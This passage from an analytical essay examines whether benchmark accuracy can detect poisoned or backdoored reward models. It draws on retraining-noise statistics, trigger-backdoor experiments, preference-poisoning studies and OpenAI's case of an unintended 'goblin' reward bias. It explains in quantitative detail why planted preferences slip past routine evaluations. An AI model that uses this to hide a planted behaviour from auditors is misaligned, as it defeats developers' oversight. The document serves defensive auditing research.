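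Margins on a general benchmark are better used to find individual items that changed by an unusual amount. If retraining changes margins by a standard deviation of 1 and the noise is normal, about 0.2 of the 2,985 items would be expected to move by more than 4 by chance. A bonus of 5 would push about eight of the ten Brellis items past that point. The company could then read those eight and notice what they have in common, even if it had not suspected kettles beforehand.

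Some of the test items that rarely flip may be the most valuable for detecting a planted preference. An honest retraining would seldom reverse a comparison with a wide margin, so a flip there would be strong evidence that something else had changed. Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions that rarely flip, because they make the test more expensive without helping to detect a general decline. In one large test, they found that almost half the questions never flipped in ten noisy runs.

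Two practical problems could weaken this method. Two reward models may use different scales, so the company would have to standardise the margins before comparing them. Retraining noise may also produce large changes more often than a normal distribution would, which could make the eight Brellis items hard to pick out from dozens of outliers caused by noise. The company could check for this by retraining on clean data a few times and counting how many margins move that far.

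## How retraining noise hides a drop

Ideally, the company would compare its new reward model with one trained in exactly the same way but without the planted pairs, so that any difference between their scores would be due to the attack. In practice, it has to use a model from a separate training run, and scores differ between runs even when nobody has tampered with the data.

### Why a clean twin is hard to make

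To train a clean twin, the company would have to know which pairs the attacker planted, in which case it wouldn't need the test. It could leave out everything the supplier provided, but that would also remove the supplier's honest comparisons. The old reward model is even less comparable, because the company probably trained it on less data and perhaps started from a different language model. An outside auditor may have no access to the training data.

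Even if the company could identify the planted pairs, retraining without them on the same seed wouldn't isolate their effect. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, changed a single random bit in a network's initial weights and got networks that disagreed with each other about as much as networks trained from different seeds. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, replicated this result but found that it depends on how long training lasts. Removing planted pairs is a larger change than one bit because it alters the batches the model trains on.

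Two training runs can differ even with the same seed and the same data. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) found considerable variation between training runs of a Go-playing program with the same seed. One cause is rounding, which makes the sum of a long list of numbers depend slightly on the order of addition. Parallel processors don't always add in the same order.

Reward models vary between training runs mainly because of differences in the initial weights, the order of the training data and the pretrained language model underneath. Usually only a small part of a reward model starts from random weights. The rest comes from the pretrained base, which was itself trained with its own seed. Jordan reviews earlier work that disagrees about whether initial weights or data order matter more. If changing one bit is enough to cause the full amount of disagreement between runs, the company can't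 remove the noise by controlling only the initial weights or only the data order. It can avoid some of the noise by always starting from the same base.

### Measurements on reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues made the most thorough measurement in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on each of three tasks, giving 25 reward models per task and size. Two tasks used human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between chatbot answers. The third task was to judge whether one text supports another, and it used single labelled examples for training instead of preference pairs.

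The table gives the average accuracy of each set of 25 models in per cent, with the standard deviation in points.

| Model size | Reddit summaries | Chatbot answers | Factual support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| 770 million parameters | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion parameters | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

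The standard deviations range from 0.3 to 1.2 points, but the highest are for factual support. On the two preference tasks, they average about 0.6 points.

These models had similar accuracy on familiar test data but agreed much less about new answers. When two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time, on both preference tasks and at every model size. Some disagreement is expected, since several of the 16 answers may be about equally good, but models with a different pretraining seed also gave the chosen answers much lower scores than the model that had chosen them. The disagreement grew during reinforcement learning.

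Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification. The training data don't determine a single reward model, so different runs produce models that do equally well on data similar to the training set but behave differently on other data. Larger models had the same problem.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, scored RewardBench with ten reward models trained on the same set of about 50,000 preference pairs. On a scale of 1 to 20, the ten scores for a typical preferred answer had a standard deviation of about 2. Much of this variation was harmless, because one model may simply score everything higher than another. The margin between the preferred and rejected answers varied less, with a standard deviation on the median item of about 1.2 in Chat, 0.9 in Safety, 0.5 in Chat Hard and 0.1 in Reasoning.

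A question about kettles would most naturally belong in Chat, the noisiest of the four categories. The difference between two models' margins on a median Chat item has a standard deviation of about 1.7, while the earlier example of looking for unusual changes assumed 1. The average variance in Chat is also well above the median, so some items are much noisier than others. Both facts make it harder to pick out a few corrupted items by the size of their change.

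To make the ten models, Banerjee and colleagues trained one reward model, froze its network and fitted ten final layers to it, each with only 2,048 parameters. A full retraining would change the rest of the network too, so the real noise is probably even greater.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) reports the spread in reWordBench scores over three independent training runs for reward models built on a nine-billion-parameter base. reWordBench measures whether a reward model stays accurate when the wording of the items changes. The spread was fairly small for most kinds of change and particularly small for the average over all of them, as one would expect if averaging cancels part of the noise.

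### Measurements on other language models

Studies of language models that write answers, instead of scoring them, have found larger differences between seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. Its scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The gap between seeds was larger than every effect of data or method they had measured. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small model's harmfulness score was either 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

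These figures probably overstate the noise in a reward model's accuracy, because language models' scores have two sources of noise that are almost absent from reward models' scores. Language models can lose points by failing to put the answer in the requested format, as the low-scoring Greek model did on 41 per cent of questions. Many tests also sample the model's answers at random. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) sorted problems by how hard they were for a language model, and different training seeds gave somewhat different results. Repeating the procedure on a single unchanged model reproduced about 81 per cent of that disagreement.

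With only a few runs, the estimate of the spread may also be poor. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), which compares models trained on differently labelled safety preferences, the difference between two conditions had a standard deviation of 0.94 points across seeds. Without one unusual seed, it would have been 0.27.

### What a seed deviation of 0.6 points can hide

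Suppose a reward model's overall accuracy varies between clean training runs with a standard deviation σ of 0.6 points, the average for the two preference tasks. The company compares its new model with the average of k clean reference models. The new model contributes a variance of σ² and the average of the references contributes σ²/k, so the minimum detectable drop is

$$\delta=2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}}$$

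With one reference, the minimum detectable drop is 2.8 × 0.6 × √2, or about 2.4 points. More references make the clean average more precise but don't reduce the noise from the new model's own training run, so even with unlimited references the minimum is 2.8 × 0.6, or about 1.7 points.

This assumes that the company already knows σ. If it has to estimate σ from the same reference runs, it needs a stricter threshold, especially when there are few runs.

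| Clean reference runs | Minimum drop if σ is known | Minimum drop if σ is estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 points | no estimate possible |
| 3 | 1.9 points | 3.9 points |
| 5 | 1.8 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 1.8 points | 2.0 points |
| Unlimited | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |

The company would detect the 0.27-point drop from the ten-item Brellis example about 6 per cent of the time with one clean reference and about 7 per cent of the time with unlimited references, compared with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The slice would need about 63 items to lower the score by 1.7 points if accuracy on the slice fell by 0.8.

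If the company still has the suspect data, it could also retrain many times with that data, so that noise averages out on both sides. Detecting a 0.27-point drop would take about 80 runs with the supplier's data and 80 without it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning for language models, uses the same calculation. With its standard deviation across seeds of about 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per side, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99.

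Few companies would pay for 160 training runs to check one supplier. In Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, training one reward model with two billion parameters took 51 hours on four GPUs, so 160 runs would occupy the same GPUs for most of a year. The company would then learn only that the supplier's data slightly lowers average accuracy, which honest data of lower quality could also do.

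### Independent flips and shared shifts

A larger benchmark may lower the 1.7-point limit by removing part of the 0.6-point spread, depending on what causes the spread.

A reward model gets some close calls right in some training runs and wrong in others. If these items flip independently, a run may score higher by chance without producing a better model, but such differences average out as the benchmark grows. A run can also produce a model that really is slightly better or worse, which shifts its results on many items together. A larger benchmark would measure that shift more precisely but wouldn't reduce it.

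To separate the two parts, let pᵢ be the share of training runs that win item i. The result on that item has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and two independent runs disagree on it with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Churn is the average of that probability over all items. Independent flips therefore add churn/(2n) to the variance of a score on n items. With τ for the standard deviation of the shared part,

$$\sigma^2=\tau^2+\frac{\text{churn}}{2n}$$

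*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) similarly recommends measuring the spread of the total score and the consistency of individual predictions, which is one minus churn.

With 10 per cent churn and 2,300 items, independent flips alone give a standard deviation of √(0.1/4,600), or 0.47 points. If the observed spread is 0.6 points, these flips account for about 60 per cent of the variance, and τ is only 0.38 points. The minimum detectable drop on an unlimited benchmark would then be about 1.5 points with one clean reference and 1.1 points with unlimited references. The 1.7-point limit therefore applies to a benchmark of 2,300 items, and much of the spread that researchers report may come from the limited size of their test sets.

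Jordan found that nearly all the variation in accuracy between training runs of standard image classifiers comes from images flipping independently between right and wrong. The main experiment trained the same small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of labelled photographs with 10,000 test images. Accuracy averaged 94.42 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. If every image had flipped independently at its own rate, the standard deviation would have been 0.145 points, close to the observed value. A standard deviation of 0.145 points corresponds to a churn of about 4 per cent.

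Two difficult images illustrate the independence. Of the 60,000 networks, 36.2 per cent classified one correctly and 60.7 per cent the other. If the two results were independent, 21.97 per cent would have classified both correctly, and 21.83 per cent did.

The runs that scored best on some test images also had almost no advantage on others. Jordan split the test set in half and selected the quarter of runs that scored best on one half. On the other half, those runs beat the average by 0.02 points. Jordan estimates that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would vary by only 0.033 points between runs.

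Jordan also derived a rule for predicting the spread when there are two possible answers. It assumes that the runs taken together are well calibrated, so that, of the images that 70 per cent of runs put in a class, 70 per cent belong there. The variance from independent flips is then the error rate divided by 2n, which means that churn is about equal to the error rate. By this rule, a reward model with 90 per cent accuracy would have about 10 per cent churn, the figure used in the examples here.

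The rule probably overstates churn for models tested on raw human preferences. With 2,300 test items, it predicts a spread of 0.8 points for a reward model with 69.2 per cent accuracy, but the 3-billion-parameter models with that accuracy on chatbot answers varied by only 0.6 points. The comparison is rough because it depends on the size of the test set. A likely explanation is that people disagree. If 70 per cent of people prefer one answer, every training run may learn to prefer it too. The runs then agree with each other, but all are marked wrong when the labeller was among the other 30 per cent.

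### How much of the noise is shared

Jordan describes two exceptions to the finding that the shared part is small, and reward models may fall under both. One is unstable fine-tuning. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a 2018 language model, 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. In the smaller model, accuracy varied by 0.80 points between runs, with a shared part of 0.21. In the larger model, it varied by 2.24 points, with a shared part of 2.08. Developers also build reward models by adapting a pretrained language model to a new task.

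The other exception is a test that differs from the training data. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the shared part was 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 on sketches. Developers make a similar change when they test a reward model on a public benchmark. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, for instance, treats RewardBench as out-of-distribution for its models. Eisenstein and colleagues, however, measured their 0.3 to 1.2 points on data similar to the training data.

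The table gives the minimum detectable drop that each shared part would leave with one clean reference and an unlimited number of test items.

| Model and test | Shared part (τ) | Minimum detectable drop |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, ordinary photographs | 0.034 points | 0.13 points |
| Smaller BERT, paraphrases | 0.21 points | 0.8 points |
| Image classifier, sketches | 0.257 points | 1.0 points |
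| Reward model in the example above | 0.38 points | 1.5 points |
| Larger BERT, paraphrases | 2.08 points | 8.2 points |

The paired sample sizes calculated earlier assumed that flips were independent, so they are too small if retraining noise has a shared part. With 10 per cent churn and 2,985 items, a τ of 0.38 points raises the minimum detectable drop from 1.8 points to about 2.3. The problem is worse for very narrow targets. When flips were assumed independent, detecting the 0.08-point drop from a 0.1 per cent slice appeared to require 1.24 million items. But even if a reward model were as stable as the image classifiers, the minimum detectable drop would be 0.13 points, or about 0.09 with unlimited clean references, so no number of general test items would be enough to detect the corruption in a single suspect model.

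A developer can measure the shared part by training several clean models. Jordan takes the variance of the overall score across runs and subtracts the variance that independent flips would cause, given how often each item changed. A simpler check is to split the benchmark in half and see whether runs that do well on one half also do well on the other. In the example with a spread of 0.6 points, the correlation between the halves would be about 0.25. A developer would need around 120 runs to reliably distinguish that from zero, so it isn't surprising that good estimates for large reward models are hard to find.

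### Equal averages and unequal slices

Testing kettle questions separately removes most of this difficulty, because an 80-point drop on them is far larger than the ordinary noise in overall accuracy. But accuracy within a slice can be far noisier than overall accuracy.

With 10 per cent churn, a clean retraining turns about one item in 20 from a win into a loss. If items flip independently, the chance that at least eight of ten Brellis items do so is less than one in 500 million, so independent flips are not the main danger.

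The ten items may not be independent, because they all depend on how the reward model scores praise for a brand. If the training data contain few comparisons of this kind, one run may learn to score advertising slightly higher and another slightly lower. Each run would then get several of these items right or wrong together. A swing of 20 points on ten of the 2,985 items changes the overall score by only 0.07 points, so two clean models with the same overall score could differ by 20 points on the kettle items without anyone noticing.

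The Greek language model had a much larger swing. Its test included logic problems whose answers were "true", "false" or "unknown". In one case, changing only the seed reduced accuracy on problems whose correct answer was "true" from 84.7 to 17.3 per cent, while accuracy on the other two groups stayed the same. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute this to a change in which answer the model favoured by default, not to a loss of reasoning ability. An auditor who saw accuracy fall by 67 points in only one group might easily have suspected an attack.

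Noise also differs between kinds of question. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) compared eight copies of a small language model pretrained from different seeds. For each question, they measured how much the probability of the correct answer varied between copies. The standard deviation was 0.057 for a question near the stable end and 0.215 for one near the noisy end. After they adjusted for difficulty, a test with deliberately plausible wrong endings was still about three times as noisy as a test of academic and professional knowledge. They suggest that the right and wrong answers were closer together in the noisier test, so small changes between seeds could reverse the model's choice. A Brellis test in which the two answers are almost equally good could be noisy for the same reason.

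This weakens the evidence from a single significant result on a slice. Eight losses and no gains are strong evidence that the two models treat kettles differently, but they can't establish that the supplier caused the difference.

To find out how unusual the result is, the company can measure the same slice in several clean models. If the suspect model were another clean run, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The chance that it favoured Brellis more than all k clean models would then be 1/(k + 1), so the company needs 19 clean models to bring this down to 5 per cent. If the company had searched through 1,000 possible targets, the Bonferroni correction would raise the number to 19,999. Fewer would be enough if the company assumed that slice accuracy follows a normal distribution, but the Greek results give reason to doubt that, because two seeds were almost identical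 and the third was more than 7 points lower.

It takes fewer resources to retrain on the suspect data with new seeds and see whether the preference returns. A quirk of one run should usually disappear, while a preference that comes from the data should keep returning. Eisenstein and colleagues combined reward models trained from different seeds, hoping that accidental errors would cancel, but all the models shared some errors. Language models trained for helpfulness, for example, still learned to overuse formulaic answer formats.

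The company could train five models with the supplier's data and five without it, all from the same base. If the data made no difference, there would be a 1 in 252 chance that all five models trained with it would favour Brellis more than every model trained without it. At 51 hours each, the ten runs would take about three weeks on one set of processors. A positive result would show that the preference came from the supplier's data, but an honest supplier whose customers like Brellis could also provide data that had this effect. The company would still have to read the pairs that mention the brand and judge whether the chosen answers deserved to be chosen.

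## What poisoning experiments could have detected when they reported unchanged accuracy

Researchers who plant corrupted pairs themselves can train one reward model with those pairs and another without them, which the company can't do because it doesn't know which pairs are corrupted. Several teams have run this comparison and reported that accuracy on ordinary test items stayed about the same. Their results are the most direct evidence for the blind-spot view.

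Finding no drop in accuracy does not by itself show that any drop is smaller than 1 point. Suppose a clean and a corrupted model both get 72 per cent right on 2,300 items. In an unpaired comparison, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the result reasonably well, runs from a fall of 2.6 points to a rise of 2.6. This result would rule out a fall of 5 points but not one of 2.

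The minimum detectable drop in this example is larger, at 3.7 points. Researchers can calculate it from the experiment's design before they train anything, whereas the confidence interval also depends on the scores they get.

### Planted mentions of six targets

For each of two datasets, Baumgärtner and colleagues trained one clean reward model and twelve corrupted ones, one for each combination of six targets and two tones. The first dataset, HH-RLHF, consists of conversations with a chatbot, and the planted pairs amounted to 4.6 per cent of its original training pairs.

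On 2,300 ordinary test pairs, the clean model was right 71.8 per cent of the time, and the corrupted models averaged the same, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. A second test paired a planted answer with the answer that people had originally preferred. The clean model preferred the planted answer 22.2 per cent of the time, and the corrupted models preferred it 87.8 per cent of the time. The training data never contained this comparison, because the planted pairs set the planted answer against a rejected answer or against one with the opposite tone.

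A dozen such pairs would have been enough to detect a 66-point rise if nearly all the flips went the same way. The ordinary test pairs are far less sensitive to a small change. An unpaired test of the clean model against one corrupted model can reliably detect only drops of at least about 3.7 points, or 85 of the 2,300 pairs.

Averaging the twelve corrupted models improves on this. All the models faced the same test pairs, so the choice of pairs affects them alike. If the spread of 0.6 points comes from ordinary differences between training runs, the average of twelve models has a standard error of only 0.6/√12, or 0.17 points. But the researchers compared that average with a single clean model, whose own score presumably varies by about 0.6 points too. The standard error of the comparison is therefore

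$$0.6\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{12}}\approx0.62\text{ points}$$

The minimum detectable drop in the average is about 1.9 points, allowing for the uncertainty in estimating the 0.6-point standard deviation from twelve models. The confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 1.4. With twelve clean models instead of one, the minimum detectable drop would have been 0.7 points.

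The second dataset, SHP, contains pairs of Reddit replies, with preferences inferred from votes. The clean model scored 72.6 per cent and the corrupted models averaged 72.7, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The test set has 18,000 pairs from only 2,100 prompts. If pairs on the same prompt were independent, the smallest drop that an unpaired test of two models could detect would be about 1.3 points. If each model got all of a prompt's pairs right or all of them wrong, the effective sample size would be only 2,100, and the smallest detectable drop would be about 3.9 points. The real figure is somewhere in between, and calculating it would require the item-by-item results.

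The SHP results also show why a test on the target needs a clean baseline. The corrupted models chose the planted answer over the originally preferred one 89.8 per cent of the time, slightly more often than on HH-RLHF. However, the clean model already did so 64.7 per cent of the time, so the attack added only 25 percentage points. The clean model may have favoured the planted answers because a language model wrote them, in a style that scores better than that of a typical Reddit reply.

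Even a completely successful attack would probably have had almost no direct effect on overall accuracy. Suppose that, in pairs where only one answer mentions Pfizer, that answer is equally likely to be the preferred or the rejected one. An unlimited bonus for mentioning Pfizer would then lower accuracy on those pairs from 71.8 to 50 per cent. For overall accuracy to fall by 1.9 points, about 200 of the 2,300 pairs would have to be of this kind, which would be very surprising in a set of general conversations.

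Counting the test pairs that mention each target would bound the direct damage much more tightly than any accuracy comparison. The unchanged accuracy is more informative about spillover to other pairs, which on HH-RLHF probably averaged no more than about 1.4 points.

Ordinary accuracy was also a poor predictor of which attacks would do harm later. After three rounds of best-of-N training, ten of the 24 language models mentioned the target in the intended tone in at least 95 per cent of their answers, and five did so in 3 per cent or fewer. Yet the reward models' ordinary accuracy hardly varied within each dataset. The test on planted answers was a better predictor. With one exception, the attack on the language model succeeded only if the reward model chose the planted answer at least 82.8 per cent of the time.

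### A trigger that reverses the ranking

In their backdoor experiments, Rando and Tramèr targeted any prompt that contained the trigger word. They tested each reward model on about 2,200 harmlessness comparisons, first unmodified and then with the trigger added to the prompts. The table gives accuracy in per cent for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

| Poisoned share of training data | 7B, ordinary | 7B, with trigger | 13B, ordinary | 13B, with trigger |
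|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 4% | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

Poisoning just 0.5 per cent of the data cut accuracy with the trigger from 75 to 44 per cent, averaged over the two sizes. (Rando and Tramèr give this share as 0.05 per cent in one place. It was 212 examples, and 4,253 examples made up 10 per cent, so 0.5 must be right.)

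Testing the same model with and without the trigger is a good design because it removes retraining noise. In the clean models, adding the trigger changed accuracy by only 0.2 and 0.3 points, so a 31-point fall in a poisoned model is clearly an effect of the poisoning. An auditor could run the same test without a clean model for comparison, but would have to know the trigger.

The ordinary scores come from separately trained models, so retraining noise affects them. An unpaired test could detect a fall of about 3.7 points in the smaller model and 3.6 in the larger one, but the largest fall in any corrupted model was 1.6 points. That fall was in the larger model at the lowest poisoning rate, and at 5 per cent poisoning the same model scored higher than its clean version. If poisoning were causing the falls, they would probably have grown with the poisoning rate.

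Rando and Tramèr also tried poisoning only the most harmful conversations or only those on a single topic, such as murder. Across all three methods, they trained seventeen corrupted versions of the smaller model. All seventeen scored higher than the clean version on ordinary items, by 0.2 to 1.7 points. This is weak evidence that poisoning improves accuracy, because every comparison uses the same clean model. If that model's training run happened to turn out slightly worse than usual, every corrupted model would look good by comparison. Even if poisoning had no effect, the clean model would come last among the eighteen runs about 1 time in 18.

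The evidence that ordinary accuracy held up is much stronger for the smaller models than for the larger ones. Accuracy across the seventeen smaller models has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If clean runs vary by the same amount, the confidence interval excludes an average fall of more than about 0.2 points. The six larger models average 0.7 points below their clean version and vary more, so their interval includes an average fall of up to 2.8 points.

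The attack on a single topic partly supports the screening view's argument that narrow corruption is hard to keep narrow. With 3 per cent of the data poisoned in this way, the corruption spread well beyond the poisoned topic, and accuracy with the trigger fell to 30.2 per cent on the full range of harmlessness comparisons. But it did not spread to prompts without the trigger, where accuracy was 73.7 per cent.

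*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) re-tested the smaller model with 10 per cent poisoning that Rando and Tramèr had released. The model ranked 73.9 per cent of 2,312 ordinary pairs correctly. Adding the trigger reversed 1,580 of those correct rankings, or 92.5 per cent. If the wrong rankings had stayed wrong, accuracy would have fallen to 6 per cent, but Rando and Tramèr measured 27 per cent on a very similar test. The trigger therefore probably also corrected about 500 of the roughly 600 wrong rankings, which would mean that around nine in ten rankings changed while accuracy fell by only 47 points.

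However, a reversed ranking doesn't prove that a model was poisoned. The same researchers tested three reward models with no known poisoning by adding a warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one, trying up to five wordings for each pair. This reversed between 33 and 76 per cent of the models' correct rankings. An auditor who tests a model with suspicious phrases needs to know how often unpoisoned models fail the same test.

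The poisoned model scored 41.8 on RewardBench 2, compared with 87.0 and 83.0 for two leading reward models. Most developers would reject a model that scored so low, but the backdoor may not be the cause. Rando and Tramèr trained the model only on harmlessness comparisons, and another safety-trained model, with no known poisoning, scored 27.8. Without the score of a model trained the same way on unpoisoned data, nobody can tell how much of the gap, if any, comes from the attack.

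### A target as broad as safety

*SAFER* flipped labels to weaken safety judgements in general, then tested its reward models on two sections of RewardBench, Safety (740 items) and Chat (358 items). Each section makes up two-ninths of the full RewardBench score. The last column of the table estimates how much that score would fall if accuracy changed only in these two sections.

| Model | Flipped labels | Safety accuracy | Chat accuracy | Fall in full score |
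|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | None | 92.3% | 89.4% | – |
| 1 billion parameters | 0.5% | 83.1% | 89.1% | 2.1 points |
| 1 billion parameters | 5% | 71.8% | 91.3% | 4.1 points |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 94.9% | 89.1% | – |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.5% | 86.9% | 90.8% | 1.4 points |
| 3 billion parameters | 5% | 75.1% | 90.5% | 4.1 points |

Even the weakest attack lowered safety accuracy by about 8 points, a fall large enough to detect. An unpaired test on 740 items could detect a fall as small as 3.9 points in the smaller model and 3.2 in the larger.

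The result for Chat is less certain. With 358 items, the minimum detectable drop is about 6.5 points, so a single comparison could easily miss a drop of 4 or 5. The results across models are more reassuring. The researchers trained eight corrupted models, at four poisoning rates for each model size. None lost more than 1.7 points on Chat, and five scored higher than the clean model.

If accuracy is about 90 per cent in every section, the minimum detectable drop in the full RewardBench score is about 2.2 points. A developer would therefore probably notice the attack with 5 per cent of labels flipped. With 0.5 per cent flipped, the full score fell by less than this for both models. A developer who looked only at the average might accept the larger model, even though it now ranked 13 per cent of safety items wrongly, up from 5 per cent.

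*SAFER* also reports a baseline in which labels were flipped at random, which helps show how small an indiscriminate attack a benchmark can detect. With 5 per cent of labels flipped, Safety accuracy changed by less than a point in both models. Chat accuracy fell by 5.3 points in the smaller model and 4.5 in the larger. *SAFER* describes the effect of random flipping as minimal, but a fall of 5.3 points on 358 items is just significant (p = 0.04), and the similar fall in the larger model makes chance a less likely explanation. The paper makes many comparisons, so this evidence isn't strong. The Safety result still weakens the case for the screening view, because an attacker who flipped one label in twenty without trying to hide it might well have passed the Safety section.

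### Tests on what a language model writes

Many researchers who study preference poisoning train a language model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. When they report that ordinary behaviour is unchanged, they have usually measured the language model's answers rather than preference accuracy, and the two measurements have different detection limits.

In PoisonBench, Fu and colleagues measure how well a backdoor stays hidden with a stealthiness score. If f is the share of answers that mention the target, then

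$$\text{stealthiness}=1-\left|f_{\text{no trigger}}-f_{\text{clean}}\right|$$

Here the first f comes from the corrupted model on prompts without the trigger, and the second comes from a clean model. Most of the corrupted models scored above 98 per cent.

A stealthiness score can be high even when mentions of the target have multiplied, because most targets are rare to begin with. If a clean model mentions Tesla in 0.1 per cent of its answers and a corrupted model does so in 1.1 per cent, the score is 99 per cent, even though mentions have increased elevenfold.

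The rarity of Tesla mentions also makes counting them a sensitive test. In 2,000 answers from each model, the clean model would mention Tesla about twice and the corrupted model about 22 times. Even a difference of ten mentions to two would be significant (p = 0.04). An unpaired accuracy test on 2,000 pairs could reliably detect only a change of at least 2.7 points at 90 per cent accuracy, or 4 points at 72 per cent.

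Attacks on broad qualities can be harder to hide. Fu and colleagues also planted triggers meant to make answers less helpful or more harmful. In one set of experiments on HH-RLHF, they trained the same language model with five methods. Even without the trigger, the attack on helpfulness changed the helpfulness score by 9 to 21 points out of 100, while the attack on harmlessness changed the harmlessness score by less than 2.

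Tests on written answers can also understate what a model has learned. When Wu and colleagues adapted the PoisonBench method and poisoned 10 per cent of the preference pairs, the attack succeeded 30 per cent of the time on one language model and 7 per cent on another. They suggest that the planted preference carried over only partly to the answers the models wrote. Someone who looked only at the second model's answers could have thought the poisoning had mostly failed.

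Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, define unchanged behaviour as an upper limit that a test can support. Their attack makes a language model give harmful answers to violent requests written in an angry tone, and they require the rate of harmful answers on normal inputs to stay below a stated threshold. By the rule of three, finding no harmful answers to 300 randomly chosen normal prompts would support a limit of about 1 per cent, and finding none in 3,000 would support a limit of 0.1 per cent.

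Ordinary scores can even improve as a planted behaviour spreads. Lai, Carlini and colleagues found this in experiments where nobody had tampered with the reward (*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, 2026).

### A narrow fault that nobody planted

In late 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The signal gave particularly high scores to metaphors about creatures, though nobody had intended this.

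The habit didn't show up as a collapsing evaluation score or a spike in a training metric. OpenAI doesn't list the evaluations it ran or report the reward signal's preference accuracy, so outsiders can't tell how large a drop those checks could have missed. The case still shows that a narrow fault in a reward can get through a major developer's routine checks and reach users.

The fault was concentrated in the Nerdy personality, which accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

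People noticed the problem before it showed up in any metric. After users complained that the model was overfamiliar, OpenAI began to look into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. That didn't seem especially alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only months later, after a bigger rise.

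OpenAI found it by comparing outputs for the same task with and without the creature words and checking which ones the reward signals scored higher. The Nerdy signal tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. Like a test for Brellis, this comparison required knowing in advance which words to look for.

By then, mentions of goblins had risen during training by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy prompt as in responses with it, although the reward applied only to responses with the prompt. GPT-5.5 had also begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and employees testing it in the company's coding tool immediately noticed the goblins.
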